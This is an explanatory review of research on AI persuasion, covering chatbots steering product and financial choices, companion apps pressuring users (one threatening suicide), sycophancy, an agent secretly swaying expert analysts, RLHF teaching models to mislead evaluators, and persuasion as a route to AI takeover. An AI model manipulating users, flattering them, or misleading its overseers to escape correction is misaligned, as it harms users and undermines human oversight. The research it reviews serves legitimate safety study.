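The result closest to persuasion was that, after four weeks, people who had used the warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. The chatbot had talked as if it had feelings, but nobody had asked it to argue that AI is conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect, so the length of the relationship apparently matters. The change was modest, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

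The study didn't test whether attached users were easier to persuade of something unrelated, such as a tax policy, though the high-ceiling argument requires that they are. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but not enough evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

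Some companion apps already use relationships as leverage. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) describes a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed people to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The study can't measure how well these tactics work, because it had so few participants and all of them were already in such relationships. But the tactics give the AI leverage that the chatbot on the young man's laptop lacked, because closing the laptop now seems to hurt someone.

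The other line of work tests how well AI can uncover hidden information. The AI Security Institute tested 35 models in 5,060 conversations, using a game in which the models had to infer hidden facts. In earlier games with 16,000 people, participants had a reason to withhold information if they thought their partner was an AI. Gausen calls the AI systems superhuman at extracting secrets from these participants, but gives no figure for how much better they were than people.

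A persuader who can discover what someone fears or wants doesn't need a profile from a data broker. But if models became better at inferring these things, it would matter most if they also became better at using what they learned.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Much of AI's present advantage over champion debaters seems to come from how much it writes, which can't increase forever. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the AI's average message of 294 words already takes more than a minute to read. If new models stay at around 13 points in the same kind of contest, that would suggest a low ceiling on AI persuasion. If a future model clearly beat the debaters while writing no more than they did, that would be strong evidence that AI can still become more skilled at persuasion.

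The most useful experiment would give people a chatbot for six months, then have a randomly chosen half hear an argument for an unrelated policy from that chatbot and the rest hear it from an unfamiliar one. If the familiar chatbot had a much larger and longer-lasting effect, that would support the idea that relationships raise the limit on how persuasive AI can be. Finding no difference would support the sceptics, as would repeated failure to change people's religious beliefs or party loyalties.

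Success across different settings would also be stronger evidence than one impressive result. The sceptics' best historical argument is that great persuaders rarely repeat their successes, so sceptics should change their minds if the same system could recruit volunteers, win negotiations and build a political movement, outperforming the best available humans each time. A single person giving up everything for a chatbot would be much weaker evidence, because among 100 million users, something that happens to one person in a million will happen to about 100 people.

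## What could persuasive AI do to society?

The best evidence of harm from persuasive AI is about selling. A chatbot told to promote certain products can change what most people choose, usually without their noticing. Fraud and political influence are also plausible, but each depends on steps that researchers have barely tested. The same systems could make people better informed if their owners want that.

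### Selling

A company can tell a chatbot which products to push. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five frontier models.

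| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

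Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not clearly change the share of people who picked a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to sell those books. Labels reduced the share by so little that the drop could have been chance. A chatbot that hid its aim sold less but was harder to detect.

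The models rarely made things up. They praised the sponsored books, wrote about 67 more words on each, and added warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Making the other books look worse was more closely linked to success than praising the sponsored ones. However, the models praised almost every sponsored book, so the effect of praise is hard to measure. They also chose their own tactics, so the link between tactics and success may partly reflect which customers were easy to steer.

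It's less certain that the customers ended up worse off. When the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and people who care that little about a choice are probably easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them.

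Someone choosing a mortgage would have more reason to be careful and could look for information elsewhere, which the researchers had asked participants not to do. But a real advertiser could promote products that suited each customer, which might work better than promoting books at random.

### Attempted and successful manipulation

A chatbot that talks down every rival product may be manipulating its customers, but we can't tell from that alone whether the manipulation causes the sale. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied attempts at manipulation separately from their success, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason.

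The researchers measured attempts at manipulation by having an automated judge count how many of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The judge checked only the conversations about public policy. The researchers measured success by recording whether people's beliefs grew stronger or switched sides, and whether people then acted on those beliefs.

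The researchers always gave the model, Gemini 3 Pro, a covert goal, such as getting people to favour a risky investment fund over a safe one. In one version they also told it to use manipulative cues, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured the same side.

The version told to manipulate used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. The difference in results was much smaller:

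| Subject | Belief, compared with reading cards | Action, compared with reading cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs | More people agreed to sign a petition, with no clear change in donations |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs | More people invested bonus money, with no clear change in requests for advice |
| Health | The manipulative version made more people switch sides, and the other strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did | No clear change |

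In most comparisons, the manipulative version did no better than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to predict how much a model will influence people.

The changes in belief also don't prove that manipulation worked, because both versions gave ordinary arguments as well, and over 90% of the second version's replies contained none of the eight cues. The weak results for health may be partly due to the cards, which were unusually effective on that subject. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a good reason not to generalise from studies of British and American volunteers.

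### Fraud

The finance experiment resembles fraud in some ways. Participants thought they were testing an investment platform, the funds didn't exist, and talking to the AI made them more willing to invest their bonus. But they risked at most about a pound or a dollar, and they had reason to trust the researchers who recruited them.

A fraudster has to find people, win their trust and get them to send money. AI could help most by reducing the work this takes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of human workers has historically limited scams, disinformation and personal intimidation.

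Suppose that one in every 2,000 people who talk to a fraudster loses £1,000. A person who can manage 20 conversations a day would make about £1,000 every 100 days, which is probably too little to be worth the time. An AI system with the same success rate that held 20,000 conversations a day would make £10,000 a day, so it would need to be superhuman only in the number of conversations it could hold.

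The last step, getting someone to hand over their savings, has the least evidence. Giving part of a bonus to Save the Children is very different from emptying a bank account, and a bank or a relative may intervene before the money leaves. None of these experiments measured losses from actual fraud, so we can't use them to estimate how much AI has added to those losses.

### Influence for the companies that supply chatbots

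The company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience, whereas fraudsters and campaigns have to find one. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

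In this episode, a single edit changed what a chatbot told people across a large platform, which is the first step in this kind of influence. But the episode is poor evidence that the edit persuaded anyone. The replies were so out of place that users noticed them almost at once, and nobody compared the users' opinions with those of a control group.

A company that wanted to change people's minds would be more discreet, but Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot barely changed its users' views in eight weeks. Such a small effect might swing a close vote, but it's weak evidence that AI companies will gain political control.

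Hidden aims may matter more when people come to a chatbot for advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. The first tried to help, the second secretly promoted a harmful option, and the third did the same using a list of psychological tactics.

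In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial problems, they switched in about 62% of cases with the second assistant. For the helpful assistant, the paper's abstract reports 35.8% but its results section reports 28.3%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The psychological tactics did not significantly change how often people switched.

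Most participants still described the assistants with hidden aims as helpful, though some mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. In the financial problems, 13.2% did so with the second assistant and 28.9% with the third, compared with 8.1% and 9.7% in the emotional problems. Participants had no money or relationships at stake, and they might have been more careful if they had. Still, a company could apparently steer its users this way just by telling the assistant what to recommend, without any expertise in psychology.

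Competition could limit this power, but only if users notice the steering and move to another chatbot. In the bookselling experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when a chatbot promoted books without a warning.

### Influence for those who can pay

Hackenburg and colleagues also worry about who buys persuasive AI. A lobbying firm with the best system might beat a rival with a stronger case or better human advocates. In an early version of their paper, they warned of "a consolidation of influence among already-powerful actors", a line quoted by Anthropic co-founder Clark in the newsletter *Import AI 462*.

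There is good evidence that a group using AI could out-persuade one relying on skilled people, at least in text conversations with willing listeners. It's much less clear that an expensive system would beat a cheap one. In the bookselling experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models within any group, although two of them, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3, are free to download. A small open model was also as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o once a second model chose its replies.

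If persuasive AI is cheap, money will mainly buy access to people. Two campaigns could use the same chatbot, but the one with ten times the budget could contact about ten times as many voters. Rich campaigns already have this advantage in advertising, and AI may increase it by making each contact more persuasive.

Companies or governments could also keep the most persuasive systems for themselves. Clark warns that leaving persuasive AI entirely to the market would make advertising and marketing much more effective, while reserving it for governments could help authoritarian regimes stay in power. These outcomes depend on private systems being much more persuasive than publicly available ones, which experiments so far haven't shown.

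### More claims than people can check

AI could also damage public knowledge without any one group gaining power. In the contest with experts, AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Checking them all at three minutes each would take nearly two hours, so most people will check a few or none.

The increase in claims and people's difficulty in telling which are false are both well established. Knowing a subject helps only modestly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

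It's harder to show that a flood of claims would leave a whole society more mistaken. People forget much of what they hear, and most of the shift in opinion in that contest had disappeared within ten months. People also hear from friends, newspapers and opponents. They might stop trusting accurate claims along with inaccurate ones, but none of these experiments lasted long enough, or included enough conversations with each person, to test this.

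### Influence nobody intends

A chatbot can mislead someone even if nobody has given it anything to promote. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like being agreed with, so a chatbot can learn to tell users they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

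Suppose a woman wrongly suspects her colleagues of plotting against her and describes their behaviour to a chatbot every evening. A friend would probably suggest other explanations, or at least tire of the subject. A chatbot trained to please might tell her every time that her suspicions are reasonable, and she could mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

Developers have documented their own chatbots agreeing too much with users. Nobody knows how often this creates or deepens a false belief, because people who already hold one may be more likely to seek out a chatbot that confirms it. Reports of delusions after long chatbot use are hard to interpret for the same reason.

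### What could offset the harm

Rival persuaders may cancel each other out, particularly if both reach the same people. Suppose two campaigns have chatbots that move everyone they reach by 10 points, in opposite directions. If one reaches 6% of voters and the other 4%, the average opinion moves by only 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4). This canceling depends on the two sides having similar audiences, and a company that secretly steers its own chatbot has no opponent in the conversation. If both campaigns use false claims, the vote may come out much the same while voters become worse informed.

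Small organisations could gain more than large ones, which can already afford professional persuaders. In an early version of their paper, quoted by Clark, Hackenburg and colleagues mention small charities, grassroots activists, public defenders and people who represent themselves in court. The donation test supports part of this, since AI raised about three times as much as professional canvassers.

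A small charity would still have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, which is easier for a famous charity. The gain would also shrink if every charity did the same. Participants in the donation test gave away money they could have kept, so the charity's gain didn't come at another charity's expense. But a family that has already decided to give £200 this year may give it to whichever charity's chatbot reaches them first.

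People may also make better decisions with an honest adviser. In Sabour and colleagues' financial problems, people switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases after talking to the helpful assistant, compared with 5.3% after talking to the one with a hidden aim. In the emotional problems, the figures were 28.2% and 11.7%. Every participant talked to an assistant, so we can't tell how many would have improved their choice just by thinking again. But the result fits the evidence that AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The benefit depends on the assistant being accurate and on its owner wanting to help the user, and a user can't easily check either.

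### What AI developers have promised

AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They have disagreed about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion.

OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. The company said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list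 of abilities the company planned to study.

In May 2026, OpenAI listed persuasion as a risk again, this time under the name "harmful manipulation." It is one of four systemic risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. The framework sets risk levels for the other three, but not for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring a model for manipulation after release often works better than testing it beforehand.

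Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps the threshold, labelled "exploratory". A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe, large-scale harm. The company recommends only moderate security against theft for such a model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

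Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for persuading the public. Anthropic says a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation.

| Company | Main safety framework | Separate legal document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Persuasion dropped in 2025 | Lists harmful manipulation but sets no levels |
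| Google DeepMind | Exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | Not needed for this comparison |
| Anthropic | No threshold for persuading the public | Covers harmful manipulation |

All three companies recognise the risk somewhere, but only Google DeepMind gives it a threshold in its main framework. That threshold includes no minimum size for a "substantial" change in belief, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached it.

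OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for covert campaigns, where the danger depends on who is using the model and how many people they reach. But monitoring mostly detects attempts at persuasion. To learn whether they changed anyone's mind, the company would need a comparison group, which is easier to arrange in an experiment. Monitoring customers also doesn't protect them if the company itself decides to steer their opinions.

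### The EU ban

The European Union's AI Act goes further than voluntary frameworks and has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

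The ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Akbulut and colleagues use a broader definition, under which manipulation harms people even if it fails. The ban would clearly cover a chatbot that tricks a pensioner into handing over her savings. It probably wouldn't cover one that secretly steers readers towards a $7 book, even if it did this to millions of them, unless a court was willing to add up their small losses.

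Political influence is harder to classify. If a chatbot secretly changed the votes of one in a hundred people, no individual voter would lose much, but the result of a referendum might change. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot was likely to have had that effect. Finding manipulative phrases in its conversations wouldn't be enough, because in Google DeepMind's experiments such phrases were a poor guide to whether manipulation succeeded. The regulator would need to know how similar people voted without the chatbot's influence, and the company would probably hold most of the data.

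## Why does persuasion matter for human oversight of AI?

Human oversight means checking, correcting and approving what AI systems do. It relies on people's judgement, so an AI system that can be convincing even when it is wrong could weaken it. There is now good evidence that an AI agent can steer experts' decisions. The evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people is weaker than it first seemed. Nobody has directly tested whether persuasion could help an AI system take power.

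People judge AI systems at several stages, and a convincing error could do damage at each of them:

| Stage | What people judge | What a convincing error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which answers are good | Earn a high rating, so that training produces more answers like it |
| Safety testing | Reports and records of how a model behaved | Make a dangerous model look safe |
| Release | Whether the test results are good enough | Put an unsafe model into use |
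| Everyday work | Whether an agent may do something, such as delete files | Win approval for an action the person would have refused |

Persuasion is more dangerous when people can't easily check an AI's answer themselves. If an AI gives the wrong solution to a crossword clue, the letters won't fit, however well it argues. If it reports that a program of 200,000 lines has no security flaws, nobody can confirm that quickly, and a manager may have to judge the report by how thorough it seems. As AI systems take on work that people can't do themselves, more of oversight involves answers that are hard to check.

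The system doesn't have to intend any of this. But Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a system with aims its developers didn't want could intentionally influence the people who audit it. Participants in their contest were poor at spotting inaccurate claims, but they were volunteers in a short chat, while an auditor may have weeks and the original data. AI agents have sometimes deceived people in tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes being given convincing but false evidence in ordinary work.

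### Training on human approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The only measure of correctness in this process is what the raters noticed.

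Suppose raters approve every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right wins approval for 72 answers, because raters approve 12 of its 40 mistakes. If the model became more accurate and got 70 right, it would win approval for 79. If it still got only 60 right but made its mistakes convincing enough that raters approved 65% of them, it would win approval for 86, so training would favour this second change.

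Something like this has happened with real users, for example with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found rare cases in which the chatbot undermined a user's ability to make decisions. The affected users rated those conversations positively at first, so training on their ratings would have encouraged more of this behaviour. Linch counts this as a form of persuasion, even though the training process does the optimising rather than the model.

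### An experiment that later work undermined

In the best-known test of the idea, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more money for judging correctly. The 35 people who judged the answers were experienced readers, and the ten who judged the programs were students who knew the programming language.

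The researchers used two reward models for the stories. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task | Change in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
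|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

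Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of standard training, and for a while it was the clearest evidence that RLHF could teach models to mislead people. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. The chatbot was given only the beginning of each story, about a tenth of the average story's length. In 86–88% of cases, this excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

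A model that can't find the right answer can only improve its score by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer chatbot and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story produced most of the gain.

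The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and none of the human evaluations, so the programming result is unresolved, although the original code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything. That is a reasonable defence of withholding the story from the reward model but not from the chatbot, since a developer who wanted correct answers would hardly hide the material needed to find them.

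The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Their result suggests that the incentive does less harm when a model can find the right answer, because being right is then a good way to win approval. The worry is greatest for questions that neither the model nor its evaluators can answer reliably, including many about whether a new AI system is safe.

### How an agent influenced experts

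Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026), which describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. All had experience in causal inference, the practice of working out from data what caused what. Their task was to estimate how well an advisory service had worked for a fictional farming cooperative and to recommend expanding or ending it.

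Experts could reasonably disagree about five of the decisions involved, as Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
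| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Expand it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

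On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Coin flips determined which option the agent favoured, so this figure would have been about 50% if the agent had made no difference. The agent's support for an option raised the share of analysts who chose it by 72 percentage points, from about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative to about 86%. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched in 60% of cases.

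The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent preferred it, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the earlier choices shaped the estimate behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

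The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but nobody suspected that the agent's preferences were random. People asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons and not where they heard them, so leaving out the agent doesn't prove self-deception. But a manager who reads such an explanation can't tell how much independent judgement went into it.

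### Persuasion or going along?

The study can't show how many analysts the agent persuaded. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and many probably had no opinion until the agent gave them one. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, an effect in which the first suggestion in a discussion pulls everyone towards it, whether or not an AI is involved. A confident human colleague might have had a similar influence, so the result isn't evidence of superhuman persuasion.

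Following the agent wasn't a mistake either, because both options were defensible. The trial measured how much the analysts deferred to the agent, but it can't show whether they would have accepted bad advice as readily. It also used only one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

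Even so, the coding agent had far more influence than Velez and colleagues' stealth chatbot, which raised a subject people hadn't asked about. The agent gave advice on a choice the analyst had to make within the hour, and someone overseeing AI is in a much more similar position to that analyst than to the chatbot's users.

A company could respond by having people work without AI, but the work might get worse. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, compares the analyses done with AI to others done without it. Serious errors in method or code affected 55% of those done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so AI may not explain the whole difference, but few managers would ignore a difference this large.

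Telling people to be careful may not be enough. Requarth reports in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (*The Transmitter*, 2026) that warnings about biased AI don't make people better at avoiding its effects. Changing how analysts work with the agent seems more promising. Analysts could write down their own view before they ask for the agent's, or the agent could give the best argument for each option instead of arguing for only one.

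### Two AI systems and a human judge

In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and the developers reward whichever one convinces the judge. Each system therefore has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question alone.

For example, a company asks whether a 300-page contract lets it cancel an order. One system says yes and quotes clause 14. The other points out that clause 212 overrides clause 14 for orders of this size. The judge has to read two clauses instead of 300 pages. If the judge had consulted only the first system, they might have read clause 14, found the quotation accurate, and cancelled the order.

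Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood when a skilled opponent is looking for mistakes. Researchers have tested this with questions about stories that the judge hasn't read in full. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that greater persuasive skill helped the judges in this setting, because the side defending the right answer became more persuasive too.

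When an AI persuades someone without an opponent, no one is there to point out its errors. The conspiracy experiments of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues weren't debates, but their corrective second conversation worked, which suggests that hearing a reply can protect people who couldn't spot the errors themselves.

Debates about stories are an easy case because a quotation can settle many of them. A judge deciding whether a new model is safe may have no comparable passage to look up. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of AI assistance for human evaluators haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters most here. If two copies of the same model debate, both might miss the same flaw, and the judge wouldn't hear about it from either.

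Debate also can't identify the right answer when two options are equally defensible, as in the farming study, but it would have shown the analysts that they had a choice.

### Persuasion as a route to takeover

The most serious concern is that AI systems could gain control that people can't take back. Linch argues that superhuman manipulation is key to many of the earliest and most likely routes to such a takeover, and that people working on AI safety give it too little attention. One reason to agree is that an early system would have no army and few machines of its own, so it would need people to give it money and access, carry out its plans, or leave it running. Linch adds that persuasive AI could be disastrous even without a takeover if it spread false beliefs that left people less able to manage the arrival of more powerful systems.

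Linch later began to doubt whether superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch now also leans towards treating a pause in AI development as a higher priority. If automated research comes first, AI systems may gain other routes to power before they become exceptional persuaders. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the research, and would be less able to check it.

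Overseers usually work together, so they are harder to manipulate than volunteers in a chat. A developer can keep records, have several people review a decision, and rerun a test. Reviewers can also compare what the AI told each of them, which would expose the kind of trick that might work on isolated tenants.

Having several reviewers helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose a misleading safety report has a 60% chance of fooling any one reviewer, and any of three reviewers can block a release. If they judge independently, the chance that it fools all three is about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If all three ask the same AI system to explain the results, they may make the same mistake, and the chance that all three are fooled could approach 60%. This could happen in practice, because the agent in Anthropic's study chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned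 preferences. Three analysts who each consulted it could easily agree without having checked one another's reasoning.

A takeover by a very capable AI system might not require superhuman persuasion. If the system could break into computer networks, it might copy itself or alter its own records without convincing anyone. People may also give up control without hearing an argument, because approving an agent's requests is quicker than reading them. Oversight can therefore fail even if the AI is a poor persuader, because a reviewer who approves everything by habit will let a bad decision through.

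## Why is the risk hard to explain without exaggeration?

The risk is hard to explain without exaggeration because the term "superhuman persuasion" suggests mind control, and because people who retell the research often leave out the conditions under which the findings hold. Some listeners are then frightened, while others dismiss the idea as silly. Both mistakes can do harm, because alarm can make people distrust accurate information and reassurance can quickly go out of date.

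### A word that suggests hypnosis

In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter said they had believed for a year and a half that "superpersuasion" could exist only as hypnosis or drugs. They had imagined an ordinary conversation that somehow left the listener agreeing with the AI. Then a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception counted too, and the idea no longer seemed absurd to them.

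The friend's list is also misleading. Blackmail and bribery depend on threats and payment, while the AI systems in persuasion experiments could use only words. The commenter came to believe in superpersuasion because of tactics that those experiments never tested.

Specialists don't agree on what "persuasion" means either. Simon uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, while Linch also counts deception. So when Simon doubts that AI persuasion will change much and Linch worries about it, they are partly talking about different things.

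Elon Musk used a more dramatic word in October 2026 when he wrote on X, "So many people are going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences," and added that he might be among them. In video games, a player is one-shotted when a single hit kills them. The post had 8.44 million views by the time Tadepalli reproduced it a month later. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) pointed out that Musk neither defined the word nor gave an example. The summary of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) says Musk acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated such an ability, but he did not do so in the post.

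Taken literally, Musk's word describes a message that changes a person completely and at once. People who believe such a message is possible have good reason to panic, while those who don't can dismiss superpersuasion as hype, citing experiments in which AI moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100 and most of the effect faded within months. Both groups overlook the possibility of an AI that is simply better than the best human persuaders.

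Another commenter in the same discussion argued that every great salesman, politician or cult leader works on some people and not others, so an AI that combined their abilities might persuade most people, even if it couldn't convince every person of every claim. Nobody knows whether those abilities can be combined, but this version of the idea doesn't depend on magic. The psychologist Tom Stafford also rejects the magical version. In *Language models are persuasive*, he writes that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a citizen's mind, because chatbots persuade people the same way other people do, with evidence and arguments.

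### Retelling the June contest

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues released a paper on a contest between AI and expert persuaders, titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In November they changed the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and toned down the last paragraph. They had originally written that AI was better at changing minds in conversation than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". They now wrote that it was more capable "in text-based conversation" than the experts they tested, and warned that its advantage over strangers might not extend to people whom the audience already knows and trusts.

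These changes came too late for the early coverage. Clark titled an issue of his newsletter "Superpersuasion" and headed the item on the contest "AI can decisively out-persuade humans". He specified in the item that the persuasion was text-based and that people could match an AI held to human speed, but someone skimming the headings would have missed these limits.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) reused the June title and made it more impressive by adding the kinds of experts the AI had beaten. The article also predicted that AI would probably become even more persuasive because its knowledge and speed keep improving. More speed may not help much, since people already needed more time to read the AI's average message than the AI needed to write it.

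The AI Security Institute said AI can outperform experts "in short text conversations", in a review of dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in total. In December, that limit was again left out of a headline, *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also credited the finding to a single "UK Study of 80,000 People", although only 6,923 people took part in the contest that the headline describes. The body of the article correctly calls the institute's work a review and ends with a fair account of what it can't prove.

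Researchers use the dramatic language too. Three months before the contest results came out, the lead author gave a talk at Cambridge, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026), with the subtitle "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". The subtitle is defensible in the narrow sense of "superhuman", but few people outside the field know that sense.

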